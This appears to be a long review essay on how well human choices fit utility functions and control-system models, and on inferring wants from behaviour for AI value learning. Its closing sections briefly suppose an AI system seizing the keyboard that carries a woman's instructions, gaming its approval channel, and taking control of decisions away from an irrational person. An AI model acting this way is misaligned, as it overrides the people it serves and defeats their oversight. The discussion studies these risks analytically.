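In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that such choices don't have to come from circular preferences. In their example, a student and his adviser can meet at the alumni centre, the library or the coffee shop, and he repeatedly offers her a choice between two of them. She teaches next to a different one on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and always picks the nearer of the two he offers. Her preferences are consistent on any given day, but they change with where she is teaching. Over many weeks,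 she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

If someone's ranking changes from one choice to the next but is always a proper ranking, her choices still have to satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

This is because every ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. Another adviser who made the same choices 90%, 90% and 30% of the time would have P(x over z) = 0.7, giving 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. No mixture of rankings could produce those percentages, even though his majority choices fit the ranking x, y, z.

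For Tversky's student with the clear circle, the gambles a, c and e give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over the limit. But he made only 20 choices for each pair, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate a 34% probability that someone with shifting rankings would depart from the inequalities at least this much by chance. In their reanalysis, only one of the eight students clearly broke the inequalities, although Tversky had selected all eight as likely to be inconsistent. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 Illinois students whom they hadn't selected for inconsistency, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices, and again only one clearly broke the inequalities.

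This defence of transitivity doesn't show that people have a fixed utility function, because a person's utility function changes whenever their ranking does. The adviser does have a stable want, to walk less, and an observer who knew her timetable could infer this. Nobody has identified similar information that would explain the students' choices between gambles.

Later researchers disagree about whether Tversky's result replicates. *Risky decision making* lists three attempts that didn't reproduce his pattern, including the one in Illinois, but Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, count several that did. They reanalysed Tversky's data together with four replications, 116 people in total, using models in which a person weighs the difference in prize against the difference in chance, without giving either gamble a value of its own. In these models,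 a person's preferences form a circle if an extra 1/24 chance of winning counts for less than an extra 25 cents, but an extra 4/24 chance counts for more than an extra dollar.

A model that produces circles in majority choices was the best one for about 30% of the 116 people by one statistical method and 35% by another. These figures count 26 people whose data are missing as consistent. Among the 90 with data, the proportions are 38% and 46%, but these are probably too high for people in general, because the original researchers had dropped the 26 for seeming unlikely to produce circles.

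Ranyard and colleagues also used people's choices in one session or set of gambles to predict who would be inconsistent in another. Of the 29 people they expected to be inconsistent, 19 were, compared with 4 of the 31 they expected to be consistent, so the circles are not just accidents. But this result alone doesn't rule out shifting rankings, because the adviser would also produce her circle again next term. The stricter inequality is a better test of that. The best models violated it for 16% of people by one method and 23% by the other, but for at most one in 18 of the Illinois students.

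How long people take to choose is another way to separate preferences from mistakes. People tend to choose slowly when two options seem almost equally good, which is also when they are most likely to make a mistake. If mistakes caused the circles, most circles should therefore contain at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, checked this in two existing datasets. In one, where 60 people had each made 960 choices, 54% of the circles contained only choices that were fast for the person making them. In the other, 90% did.

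Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also devised a stricter test. A person counts as preferring x to y only if, for every time limit, the choices made within it include at least as many of x as of y. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. These preferences form a circle, and all three passed the test. Another participant's choices also formed a circle, with percentages of 55, 80 and 60, but one pair failed the test, so they didn't count that circle as real.

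They conclude that no theory of transitive preferences plus noise can explain the circles that pass. This assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, which a lot of evidence supports. Circles also seem able to run in either direction. This participant chose the better chance in small steps and the larger prize in a big one, the reverse of what Tversky's students did.

These experiments count against the strict agent model, at least for a minority of people and for gambles that researchers designed to elicit circular choices. They don't support the control-system model either, because a set point gives no reason to expect someone to choose e over a. They suggest that people sometimes compare options feature by feature without working out what each option is worth.

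### Consistency in Dutch households

Most of these participants were students. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts changed every time.

A shopper's choices can illustrate an inconsistency in this kind of test. On Monday apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and she spends £10 on two apples and four oranges, when four apples and two oranges would have cost £8. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she spends £10 on four apples and two oranges, when two apples and four oranges would have cost £8. Each day she turns down a cheaper basket that she buys for £10 on the other day, and no utility function that values more fruit above less can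 explain both choices.

The researchers scored consistency by how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove all such contradictions. The shopper scores 0.8, because her contradiction disappears once each budget is too small to buy the basket she turned down. Someone with no contradictions scores 1. The Dutch participants averaged about 0.88, so their choices were much closer to fitting a utility function than random choices would be, but most participants were not perfectly consistent. People with more education and higher incomes tended to score higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education. Consistent people might manage money better, but the survey can't rule out other explanations.

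A high score is weaker evidence for agency than it looks, because simple rules can produce one. The test shows only whether some utility function fits the choices. Someone who always puts everything into the first account scores 1, although she often passes up an equally likely larger prize. Someone who always buys equal amounts in both accounts also scores 1, without having to weigh one thing against another.

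### Predicting choices without a fixed utility function

With enough data, researchers can let a computer search for the best theory instead of testing theories one at a time. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) collected people's choices online for about 13,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict them, restricting each network to the form of a particular theory. One network had to weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. Others could distort the probabilities, as people often seem to do. In the least restricted network, the value of one gamble could depend on the other.

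The unrestricted network predicted best once it had enough data. This fits with Ranyard and colleagues' finding that some people compare the differences between gambles instead of valuing each one separately. But Peterson and colleagues got close to the same accuracy with a much simpler model, which had two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities and mixed them according to the features of the problem. Modeling people's choices may therefore require more than one utility function rather than none.

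Some of the complexity may come from the online setting. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) found that networks trained on these data made systematic errors when predicting choices from a laboratory study. Much of this error could arise because online participants chose more randomly, which corresponds to a lower β in the Boltzmann formula.

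Centaur, a large language model trained to predict human choices, has no explicit utility function. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained it on text versions of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, to predict what each participant did next. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had built for that task. It also did well when they changed a task's story or structure.

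This bears on Steiner's exchange with Taylor about whether a model could predict people without a part that represents their wants. A model apparently can do this for the next choice in a psychology experiment, although something like a utility function might still be encoded in the network's billions of weights. But predicting what someone will choose isn't the same as finding out what they want. If Centaur correctly predicts that a student will make Tversky's circular choices, a system meant to help him still has to decide which of those choices to respect.

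Other researchers doubt that Centaur works as people do. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play through experiments using its own earlier choices as the record, and its behaviour drifted away from that of human participants. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced a task's instructions with an order to give one particular answer. Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given under the original instructions. A person would have noticed that the task had changed, and Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that adapts to such changes.

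### Opposing a disturbance that nobody can see

The best evidence for control systems comes from tracking tasks. A participant uses a joystick to keep a cursor on a mark while a program pushes the cursor left and right in a smooth, irregular pattern. She can't see this disturbance separately, because the cursor's position is the sum of her movement and the program's. Yet her hand movements mirror the disturbance almost perfectly, with a correlation close to −1, and have little correlation with the cursor, the only thing she can see moving. If she were responding to the cursor's position as a stimulus, one would expect the reverse.

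In *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory in tracking studies*, Parker, Willett and colleagues (2020) looked for every published study that simulated people's tracking with a model from Powers's theory. They found 13, with only 53 participants in total. The studies supported the claims that people act against disturbances and that each person tracks to their own target, which may be slightly off the mark. Models with several levels could also reproduce more complicated tracking. But no study modelled reorganisation, Powers's account of how people learn, and the range of tasks was narrow. Because the review covered only studies that used models from Powers's theory, it provides little evidence on whether a rival model would have done better.

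*Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity and parameter consistency* (Parker, Tyson and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier, more demanding test, in which 20 adults followed a moving target in 45 one-minute trials, the last 15 of them a week after the others. The researchers fitted a control model to each person's first trials. Each model predicted that person's later tracking better than models fitted to other people did, and the fitted parameters changed little over the week. This supports Kennaway's earlier claim that a few parameters describe how a person performs laboratory control tasks.

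The main rival theory also uses feedback. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) proposes that the brain corrects movements in whatever way minimises a combination of task errors and effort. The brain should therefore leave alone any deviations that don't affect the task.

Suppose someone has to press on a plate with both hands, with a total force of 20 newtons. Her left hand is pressing with 12 and her right with 10, so the total is 2 too high. If each hand had its own set point of 10, the left hand would ease off by 2 and the right would do nothing. If effort is the sum of the squared corrections, this takes an effort of 2² = 4. Easing off by 1 with each hand fixes the total just as well and takes an effort of only 1² + 1² = 2. A controller that minimises effort therefore brings the hands to 11 and 9 and leaves them there.

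People do behave like this. Todorov and Jordan found that when people moved a hand through a series of targets, their paths varied less at the targets than between them. Jörn Diedrichsen's *Optimal task-dependent changes of bimanual feedback control and adaptation* (2007) resembles the plate example. Participants moved either two cursors, one with each hand, or a single cursor placed midway between their hands. When a robot pushed one hand off course, participants corrected with only that hand if there were two cursors, but with both hands if there was one.

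A follower of Powers could fairly answer that these people are controlling the total force, or the single cursor, and that a higher loop shares the work between the hands, since the two theories overlap a great deal. As with the heater in the shed, a change in costs is a better test than good control alone, because an optimal controller should find the new lowest-cost way to reach the same target.

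*Muscle coordination is habitual rather than optimal* (2012) tested whether people minimise effort and found that they didn't, at least within the time the experiment gave them. De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll recorded the electrical activity of participants' wrist muscles and used it to move a cursor. They then changed the program so that one muscle no longer had any effect, as though it were paralysed. It would have taken the least effort to stop using that muscle, but participants worked all their muscles harder in the old pattern, including the useless one. They still kept the cursor on target, as Powers would expect.

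There is much less evidence about needs such as hunger. Slime Mold Time Mold discuss a study in which 14 men ate pizza on two occasions. The men ate about 1,500 calories when asked to stop at "comfortably full", and over 3,000 when asked to eat until they couldn't manage another bite. In Slime Mold Time Mold's interpretation, the hunger governor stopped voting for pizza once the men were comfortably full, and a wish to please the researchers then kept them eating until the satiety governor's votes against cancelled it out. One man ate almost three times as much on the second occasion, so his satiety governor may be weak.

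An economist could explain the same behavior by saying that the man enjoys each slice less than the last and wants to keep his agreements. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the size of each error signal, which Slime Mold Time Mold admit nobody can do yet. They suggest letting people eat salty food until they want no more, so that everyone's error is near zero, and then timing how long each person takes to go back for some. But a quick return could mean either a strong salt governor or a body that uses up salt quickly.

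### Making an outcome worthless

The standard laboratory version of the school leaver's test is called outcome devaluation. An animal or a person learns to do something for a reward, then the experimenter makes the reward worthless and tests whether the behaviour stops. The experimenter gives no rewards during the test, because otherwise the subject could learn from scratch that the action is no longer worth doing.

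In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation* (1982), Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repulsive by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat. Psychologists call the behaviour of the rats that cut back goal-directed, and that of the rats that kept pressing a habit. Such a habit fits neither the agent model nor the control-process model, because it serves no current goal and doesn't keep any quantity near a target.

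Anthony Dickinson, who did much of this research, tells a story that complicates the idea of a goal. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon on a hot day and found it very refreshing. That evening he drank too much wine and was sick. The next day he went looking for more watermelon, and didn't discover that it now disgusted him until he encountered it again. His body had already acquired the aversion, but he was still planning based on how much he had enjoyed watermelon the day before.

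Bernard Balleine found a similar effect in rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry. When he later tested them full, they pressed less only if they had already eaten that food on a full stomach and so could have learned that it was worth little to them then. If the hunger signal drove lever pressing directly, the full rats should have pressed less even without that experience. The result better fits Byrnes's account, in which innate signals teach a planning system what is worth having. It also fits Wentworth and Lorell's claim that a person can be wrong about her own values, since Dickinson would have said he wanted watermelon if anyone had asked.

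The evidence on habits in people is surprisingly weak. In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009), Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty had participants press keys for sweets or crisps, then eat one of the two until they no longer wanted it. Participants who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack. Those who had trained for three days pressed for it about as much as before, like the overtrained rats.

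De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) could not replicate this result. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* reports five experiments, two of which tried to repeat the snack study. The others used tasks in which people avoided something unpleasant or had to stop responding to pictures whose rewards had lost their value. Longer training did not make people less flexible in any of the five. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) then ran a preregistered study across four laboratories, reported in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, and again found no overall effect of training duration. An unplanned analysis suggested that longer training might produce habits in people who are less prone to stress, but this would need a separate test.

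People sometimes act out of habit rather than for a goal, but a participant who knows she is in an experiment, has just eaten too many crisps and has time to think can easily work out that she should stop pressing. *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that limited this time. People practised for several days which key to press for each symbol, and then had to learn different keys for some of them. They made few mistakes when they could respond at their own pace. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, they often pressed the old key, because the habit remained and they no longer had time to override it.

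Familiar surroundings can lead people to eat food they don't like. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema visitors fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as the fresh, although they didn't like it. They ate less of it if they watched in a meeting room, or if they had to use the hand they didn't normally eat with. A value learner that inferred preferences from how much people ate would conclude that these people like stale popcorn, and would reach a different conclusion if it observed them in the meeting room.

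The agent model works best when people have time to think and know that the value of an outcome has changed, as in de Wit and colleagues' experiments. In continuous tracking, a control model with a few fitted parameters works very well, though optimal feedback control better explains how people share a correction between two hands. When two gambles differ in both prize and probability, models that compare the options predict choices better than any fixed utility function. Under time pressure or in a familiar setting, such as a usual seat at the cinema, people's past behaviour may predict what they do better than either their goals or their set points.

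## What behaviour alone can reveal about a person's wants

Suppose a learner knew exactly what a woman would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it still couldn't work out what she wants from her behaviour alone.

### One behaviour, many possible wants

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the planner turns a reward function into a policy. Everything about how she pursues her wants, including her skill and her biases, belongs to the planner. A pair explains her policy π if

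*p*(*R*) = π.

The learner knows the policy π and has to find the reward function *R*. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. This is easy to prove, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Some of the pairs are strange. The resident who turns up her heating at six could be any of these people:

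| Her planner | Reward for turning the dial up | Reward for leaving it | What would help her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | A warm house |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | A cold house |
| Turns the dial up at six, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes any difference |

The reward function in the top row is the kind Shah used to show that every policy maximises something. The middle row describes someone who is perfectly anti-rational and wants the opposite. The resident's heating records don't rule this out, but we reject it because of what we already think about people.

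IRL has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling all of someone's rewards doesn't change which options she prefers, so it's harmless if a learner can't tell the difference. Some reward functions lead to the same best choices in one environment and different ones in another, so a learner can tell them apart by watching a rational person in enough environments. The ambiguity between planners remains even after the learner has watched her in every environment, because each pair in the table can account for everything she does.

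A helper that knows nothing about the planner also has no strategy that is safe whatever the person wants. Suppose that rewards run from −1 to 1 and the helper must either heat the house or leave it cold. If it heats the house, it could fall 2 points short of the best result, because heat may be worth −1 to the person and cold 1. If it tosses a coin, it falls at most 1 point short on average, and no other strategy guarantees better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

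### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory doesn't help us infer a person's wants from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

No pair that explains a person can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces that policy. The strange pairs in the table come very close to this limit, since each is just the policy with a little code around it. If the shortest program for the resident's behaviour were a million bits long, the pair in which she wants nothing might be a few hundred bits longer. The sensible pair could be shorter than that pair by only a similarly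 small amount.

Simplicity also can't separate the sensible pair of planner and reward function from its opposite. For any pair, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before it uses them. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, but under the new reward function the person wants the opposite of everything she wanted under the original.

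Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would have to contain both facts and count them as mistakes. What counts as a mistake also depends on who is judging. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational.

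This is the weakest step in their case. Behaviour can often be described more briefly in terms of goals, as Dennett argued, so the shortest program for a person's policy might already contain something like her wants and her biases. The sensible pair of wants and biases would then be about as short as the strange ones, but a learner that preferred short programs would still have no reason to choose it.

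Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Penalising programs that take a long time to run seems to count against the top row of the table, where the planner has to check every action to find the one with a reward of 1. But it doesn't count against the explanation that the person wants nothing, because that planner doesn't use the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three rows, but a learner could then explain half of a person's life with the top row and the other half with the bottom row.

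People can still judge each other's wants, and they often agree. If a woman leaves her umbrella on the train, other passengers assume that she forgot it, not that she wanted to get rid of it. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must be relying on more than what they see. They use beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A learner would need some of these built in, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple ones would let it learn the rest from data.

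One such assumption might be about how a person's brain works rather than what the person does. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She could fold, but she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing cards. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and have judged from his confident play that his hand must be even better. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but one version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half.

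Anyone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell which version she was if they knew which part represented her chance of winning. Neurons aren't labelled to show this, as the variables in a computer program might be. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only if the observer already assumes that she is fairly rational.

### Whether there is a true answer to find

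Armstrong and Mindermann write as though a person has a true reward function, and they show that data on her behaviour can't identify it. Their theorem doesn't address other facts about her. Steiner claims that no single description of her wants is the true one, even given every fact about her, including facts about her neurons.

Neither claim implies the other. A robot might have a reward function written in its code, which would settle what it is maximising. The theorem would still apply, since someone who sees only the robot's movements can't recover the code. The theorem is therefore not evidence that people lack true wants. A brain scan that somehow picked out one pair for Alice wouldn't refute Steiner either, because he could ask why that way of labelling her neurons was the right one.

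In practice the two views are closer than this suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair "reasonable" if it fits human judgements about rationality, and they stress that these judgements vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions. If only these judgements make a pair correct, several pairs may be equally correct, which is nearly Steiner's view. The remaining disagreement is about whether a normative assumption about a person's wants can be false even though everybody accepts it. It can be if the person has true wants. If Steiner is right, there is no hidden fact for the assumption to match, though people can still have better or worse reasons for choosing it.

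### What happens when a learner drops its assumptions

The experiments in which Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases show the theorem's effect in practice. They simulated twelve kinds of people, including optimal, short-sighted and overconfident ones, who moved around grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. After a learner had inferred the rewards, a planning system found the best route according to them. Because the people were simulated, the researchers knew the true rewards and could calculate how much of the maximum this route earned:

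| What the learner did | Average share of the possible reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people are Boltzmann rational | 79.7% |
| Learned how people plan from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned how people plan, starting from the assumption that they are optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned how people plan with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The learner in the bottom row best predicted what people did. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from an optimal planner. Its planner and reward function predicted well together, but the reward function was almost useless by itself. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a learner has correctly inferred what a person wants.

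Optimality is a normative assumption, and starting from it helped even though most of the simulated people were not optimal. Keeping to it rigidly was much riskier. When the simulated people's only fault was random mistakes, a learner that assumed perfect choices earned 8.5% of the possible reward, while one that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned 90.7%.

Biases without random mistakes often did less damage. With exact calculations in place of the neural network, a learner that assumed optimality earned 96.1% for people who gave in to temptation and 87.5% for short-sighted people. Shah and colleagues suggest that results like these occur because knowing which square is best is nearly enough on these grids, and someone who reaches it by a foolish route still shows where it is. That explanation wouldn't carry over to most of life.

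### How accurate the model of the person has to be

Every model of human behaviour will contain some errors, so value learning depends on small errors having small effects. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) found that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but argued that they usually won't.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a learner has to infer whether she likes high or low numbers. She picks 1, so the learner infers that she likes high ones. In fact she likes low numbers, but greatly overrates a tiny range around 1. The learner's model of her is wrong only about that tiny range, yet its conclusion is about as wrong as it could be. They prove that such a person exists for any set of observations, provided that the available actions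 form a continuous range. But the proof places her misjudgements at exactly the actions the learner saw, which would be a remarkable coincidence in real life.

They also prove a more encouraging result. Let θ be the number that describes what a person wants, and let *D* measure how far the model's predictions differ from her real choices, averaged over the situations she meets. Then, under certain conditions,

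average squared error in θ ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*.

Here *c* measures how sharply her behaviour distinguishes one θ from another. If *c* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.01, the typical error in θ is at most 0.2. A better model of people that reduced *D* to 0.0025 would halve this limit to 0.1.

The main condition is roughly that once an action stops being best as θ rises, it doesn't become best again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. The condition fails in a grid of nine squares that Hong and colleagues describe, where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. The guarantee can also be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues calculate how large *D* can become if a person has wrong beliefs about what her actions lead to. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grid experiments,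 the limit on *D* is 75,000 times the error in her beliefs, so even a small error would leave *D* practically unlimited.

Hong and colleagues found much smaller errors than this in their experiments. They had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's position. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner began with a model of a near-expert player, and its estimates steadily improved as the researchers mixed in more and more of the players' own behaviour. This was the study's only test with real people, and the learner had just one number to infer. Mixing in the players' own behaviour also guarantees that the model gets closer to the truth, while adding a new bias to a model of human beings does not.

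Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors a learner can tolerate, depending on what it needs to know. If it only needs the person's best policy, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about almost everything else in how she behaves, as long as she takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. A learner that assumes she is perfectly optimal can't tolerate any error.

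A helper often needs to know more than the best policy, because the best option may be unavailable and it then has to rank the others. A learner using the Boltzmann model can still get the full ranking right if its value for β, the person's reliability, is wrong, but only if her real β is the same in every situation and the model has no other errors. In the earlier snack example, a learner with a fixed β inferred that a tired woman's preference for crisps over apples was only half as strong in the evening as at lunch. It correctly infers that she prefers crisps at both meals, but if only one packet is left, it will save it for her lunch, although she doesn't care which meal it comes with.

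None of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount factor, the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, however small the error, the inferred reward function can be 0.5 or more away from the true one. On this scale, two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank all policies in the same way and 1 apart if they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.7 apart. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results.

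A loan illustrates how such a small error can do so much damage. Suppose a reward function gives someone 1,000 points now and takes away 1,111 next year. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the two amounts cancel out, so adding this loan to her reward function doesn't change her behaviour. If her real discount factor is 0.91, the loan has a net value of about −11 points, and one a thousand times larger has a net value of about −11,000. A learner that assumes 0.9 can't determine from her behaviour whether her reward function contains such loans, or how large they are. If the reward function it infers contains a huge one, a helper that uses that function with the correct factor of 0.91 will go to great lengths to prevent something she doesn't mind. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so real errors would often be larger than 0.01.

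The same problem arises if the learner is slightly wrong about what actions lead to, or about the behaviour itself, which it has to estimate from a limited sample. A woman who takes crisps 50.1% of the time and one who takes them 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences under the Boltzmann model, but telling them apart would take an enormous number of observations. Confusing them would not matter much, because neither woman cares much which snack she gets. However, the distance that Skalse and Abate use ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts confusing them as the largest possible mistake. They accept that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

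A learner could also avoid the loans by considering only simple reward functions. Skalse and Abate agree that this might help, but point out that the person's true reward function would have to be one of them.

Skalse and Abate also criticise the measure that Hong and colleagues used, the squared difference between two reward functions. Doubling every reward makes this difference large without changing any preference, and the difference can be tiny between two reward functions that rank everything in opposite ways. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases.

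The two groups mostly answer different questions. Skalse and Abate show what a learner can guarantee in the worst case, while Hong and colleagues show what happened in a few small tasks. The worst case matters more for a system that will act on what it learns. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments magnify small differences between the learned reward and the true one, which is why they measured the error in the reward and did not bound how badly a system might act on it.

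### Wanting enough and wanting more

These results all concern mistaken assumptions about how wants produce behaviour. A learner can model that process correctly and still infer the wrong wants because it has considered the wrong kinds of want. The disagreement between the agent view and the control-system view makes one such error likely, since a learner could easily mistake a set point for a want without limit, or the reverse.

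Suppose a woman's energy level is 40 when she sits down to eat, and each portion adds 10. She takes a portion at 40, at 50 and at 60, and refuses one at 70. Her own measure of how well off she is at level *x* is

−(*x* − 70)².

The learner assumes that she is Boltzmann rational and that more food is always better, so it only has to infer how much each portion is worth to her. She accepted three portions out of four. The best fit under the Boltzmann formula is a value of about 1.1 per portion, which gives a 75% chance that she accepts each one. The learner treats her refusal as a mistake and plans meals that take her to 100, the top of the scale. On her own measure, 40 and 100 both score −900, so she ends up no better off than before she ate.

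Watching her for a year doesn't correct this. She keeps accepting three portions out of four, and the learner only becomes more certain that each one is worth 1.1.

The error disappears quickly if the learner also considers set points. Suppose it compares the theory that more is better with the theory that she has a set point of 70, and divides her measure by 100 to allow for some mistakes. Under the set-point theory, the portions she ate are worth 5, 3 and 1 to her, and the one she refused is worth −1. This theory gives her four choices a probability of 51%, compared with 11% for the theory that more is better. If the learner starts by finding the two theories equally likely, it will favour the set point by about 5 to 1 after one meal like this and 110 to 1 after three. But this works only because she had the chance to refuse. If there had been only three portions on the table, she would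 have eaten them all, and the theory that more is better would have fitted at least as well.

The opposite error is harder to detect. Suppose another woman pays for mosquito nets for families who need them, and wants as many families as possible to have one. Each net is worth 1 to her. Money gets tighter with every net she buys, so *x* nets cost her *x*²/140 in the same units. Her total is

*x* − *x*²/140 = 35 − (*x* − 70)²/140.

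The left side describes an open-ended want with a rising cost, and the right side describes a set point of 70. They are the same function, so as long as her costs stay the same, every choice she makes about how many nets to buy fits both descriptions equally well. She buys 70 nets a year, and a learner that assumes a set point concludes that 70 is the number she wants.

Then a charity offers her 30 more nets for free. A helper trying to keep the number at 70 will turn them down, or accept them and cut her own order to 40. Either would dismay her, because the free nets don't make her own any more expensive and she would gladly have all 100. If nets became cheaper, the helper would still keep the number at 70, while she would want to buy more.

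An offer of something free is therefore a better test than a long record of ordinary choices. The woman at dinner refuses free food at 70, and the woman who buys nets accepts free nets. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even this test needs an assumption, here that people usually accept what they want and refuse what they don't. A guest who refuses more food out of politeness would mislead the learner.

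### Deciding what counts as a person's behaviour

So far the learner has known which actions were the person's own. This is easy with a thermostat, because everything it does goes through one wire to the furnace. People have no clean output channel like this. A designer might tell an AI system to treat whatever comes from a certain keyboard as a woman's instructions. But a cat can walk across the keyboard, and the AI system could take over the keyboard and type the instructions itself.

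Observing everything a person's body does wouldn't be enough to reveal what she wants. Someone would still have to decide whether a sneeze, a slip of the tongue or a signature at gunpoint counts as her choice, which is hard without already having some idea of what she wants. Her actions can also affect her later choices. If she has had four glasses of wine and orders a fifth, the order might express her wants or a temporary disturbance of them.

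The problem gets worse when the learner can influence the person it is learning from. A company may show her a manipulative advert, see her buy the product and conclude that she really likes it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, her policy covers what she does in every situation, including after manipulation, drugs or coercive brain surgery. Her behaviour alone can't show whether she is still rational and now has new wants, or whether her wants are the same and something has overridden her ability to pursue them, because both explanations fit everything she does.

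Even a helper that has chosen the second pair, and so knows her original wants, may have a reason to override her. If her own choices would achieve 60% of the reward possible under her reward function, a helper that made her decisions for her might achieve 100%. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. They add that their mathematics doesn't yet include anything like a right to mental integrity or self-determination. She may value making her own decisions, but the helper will respect this only if the reward function it has inferred includes that value.

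A capable AI system will probably learn the common sense people use to deal with cats on keyboards, because it helps with prediction. But a system that aims to maximise the approval it receives through a keyboard can detect that a cat is typing and still have no incentive to discount the input. Training a system to follow instructions as people mean them might avoid this, and roughly predicting what someone wants is easier than simulating every detail of her typing. Experiments are needed to find out whether such training works reliably. The data would still come through some channel, and a system that predicted the data perfectly would predict what someone types even when it differs from what she wants.

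Powers's test for the controlled variable seems to avoid the problem, because it doesn't depend on which muscles turned the dial in the shed. But checking that the woman herself kept the shed warm requires deciding what counts as part of her and what counts as part of the shed. If the heater has its own thermostat, the temperature will hold steady whether or not she cares about it.

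## How value learning would have to change

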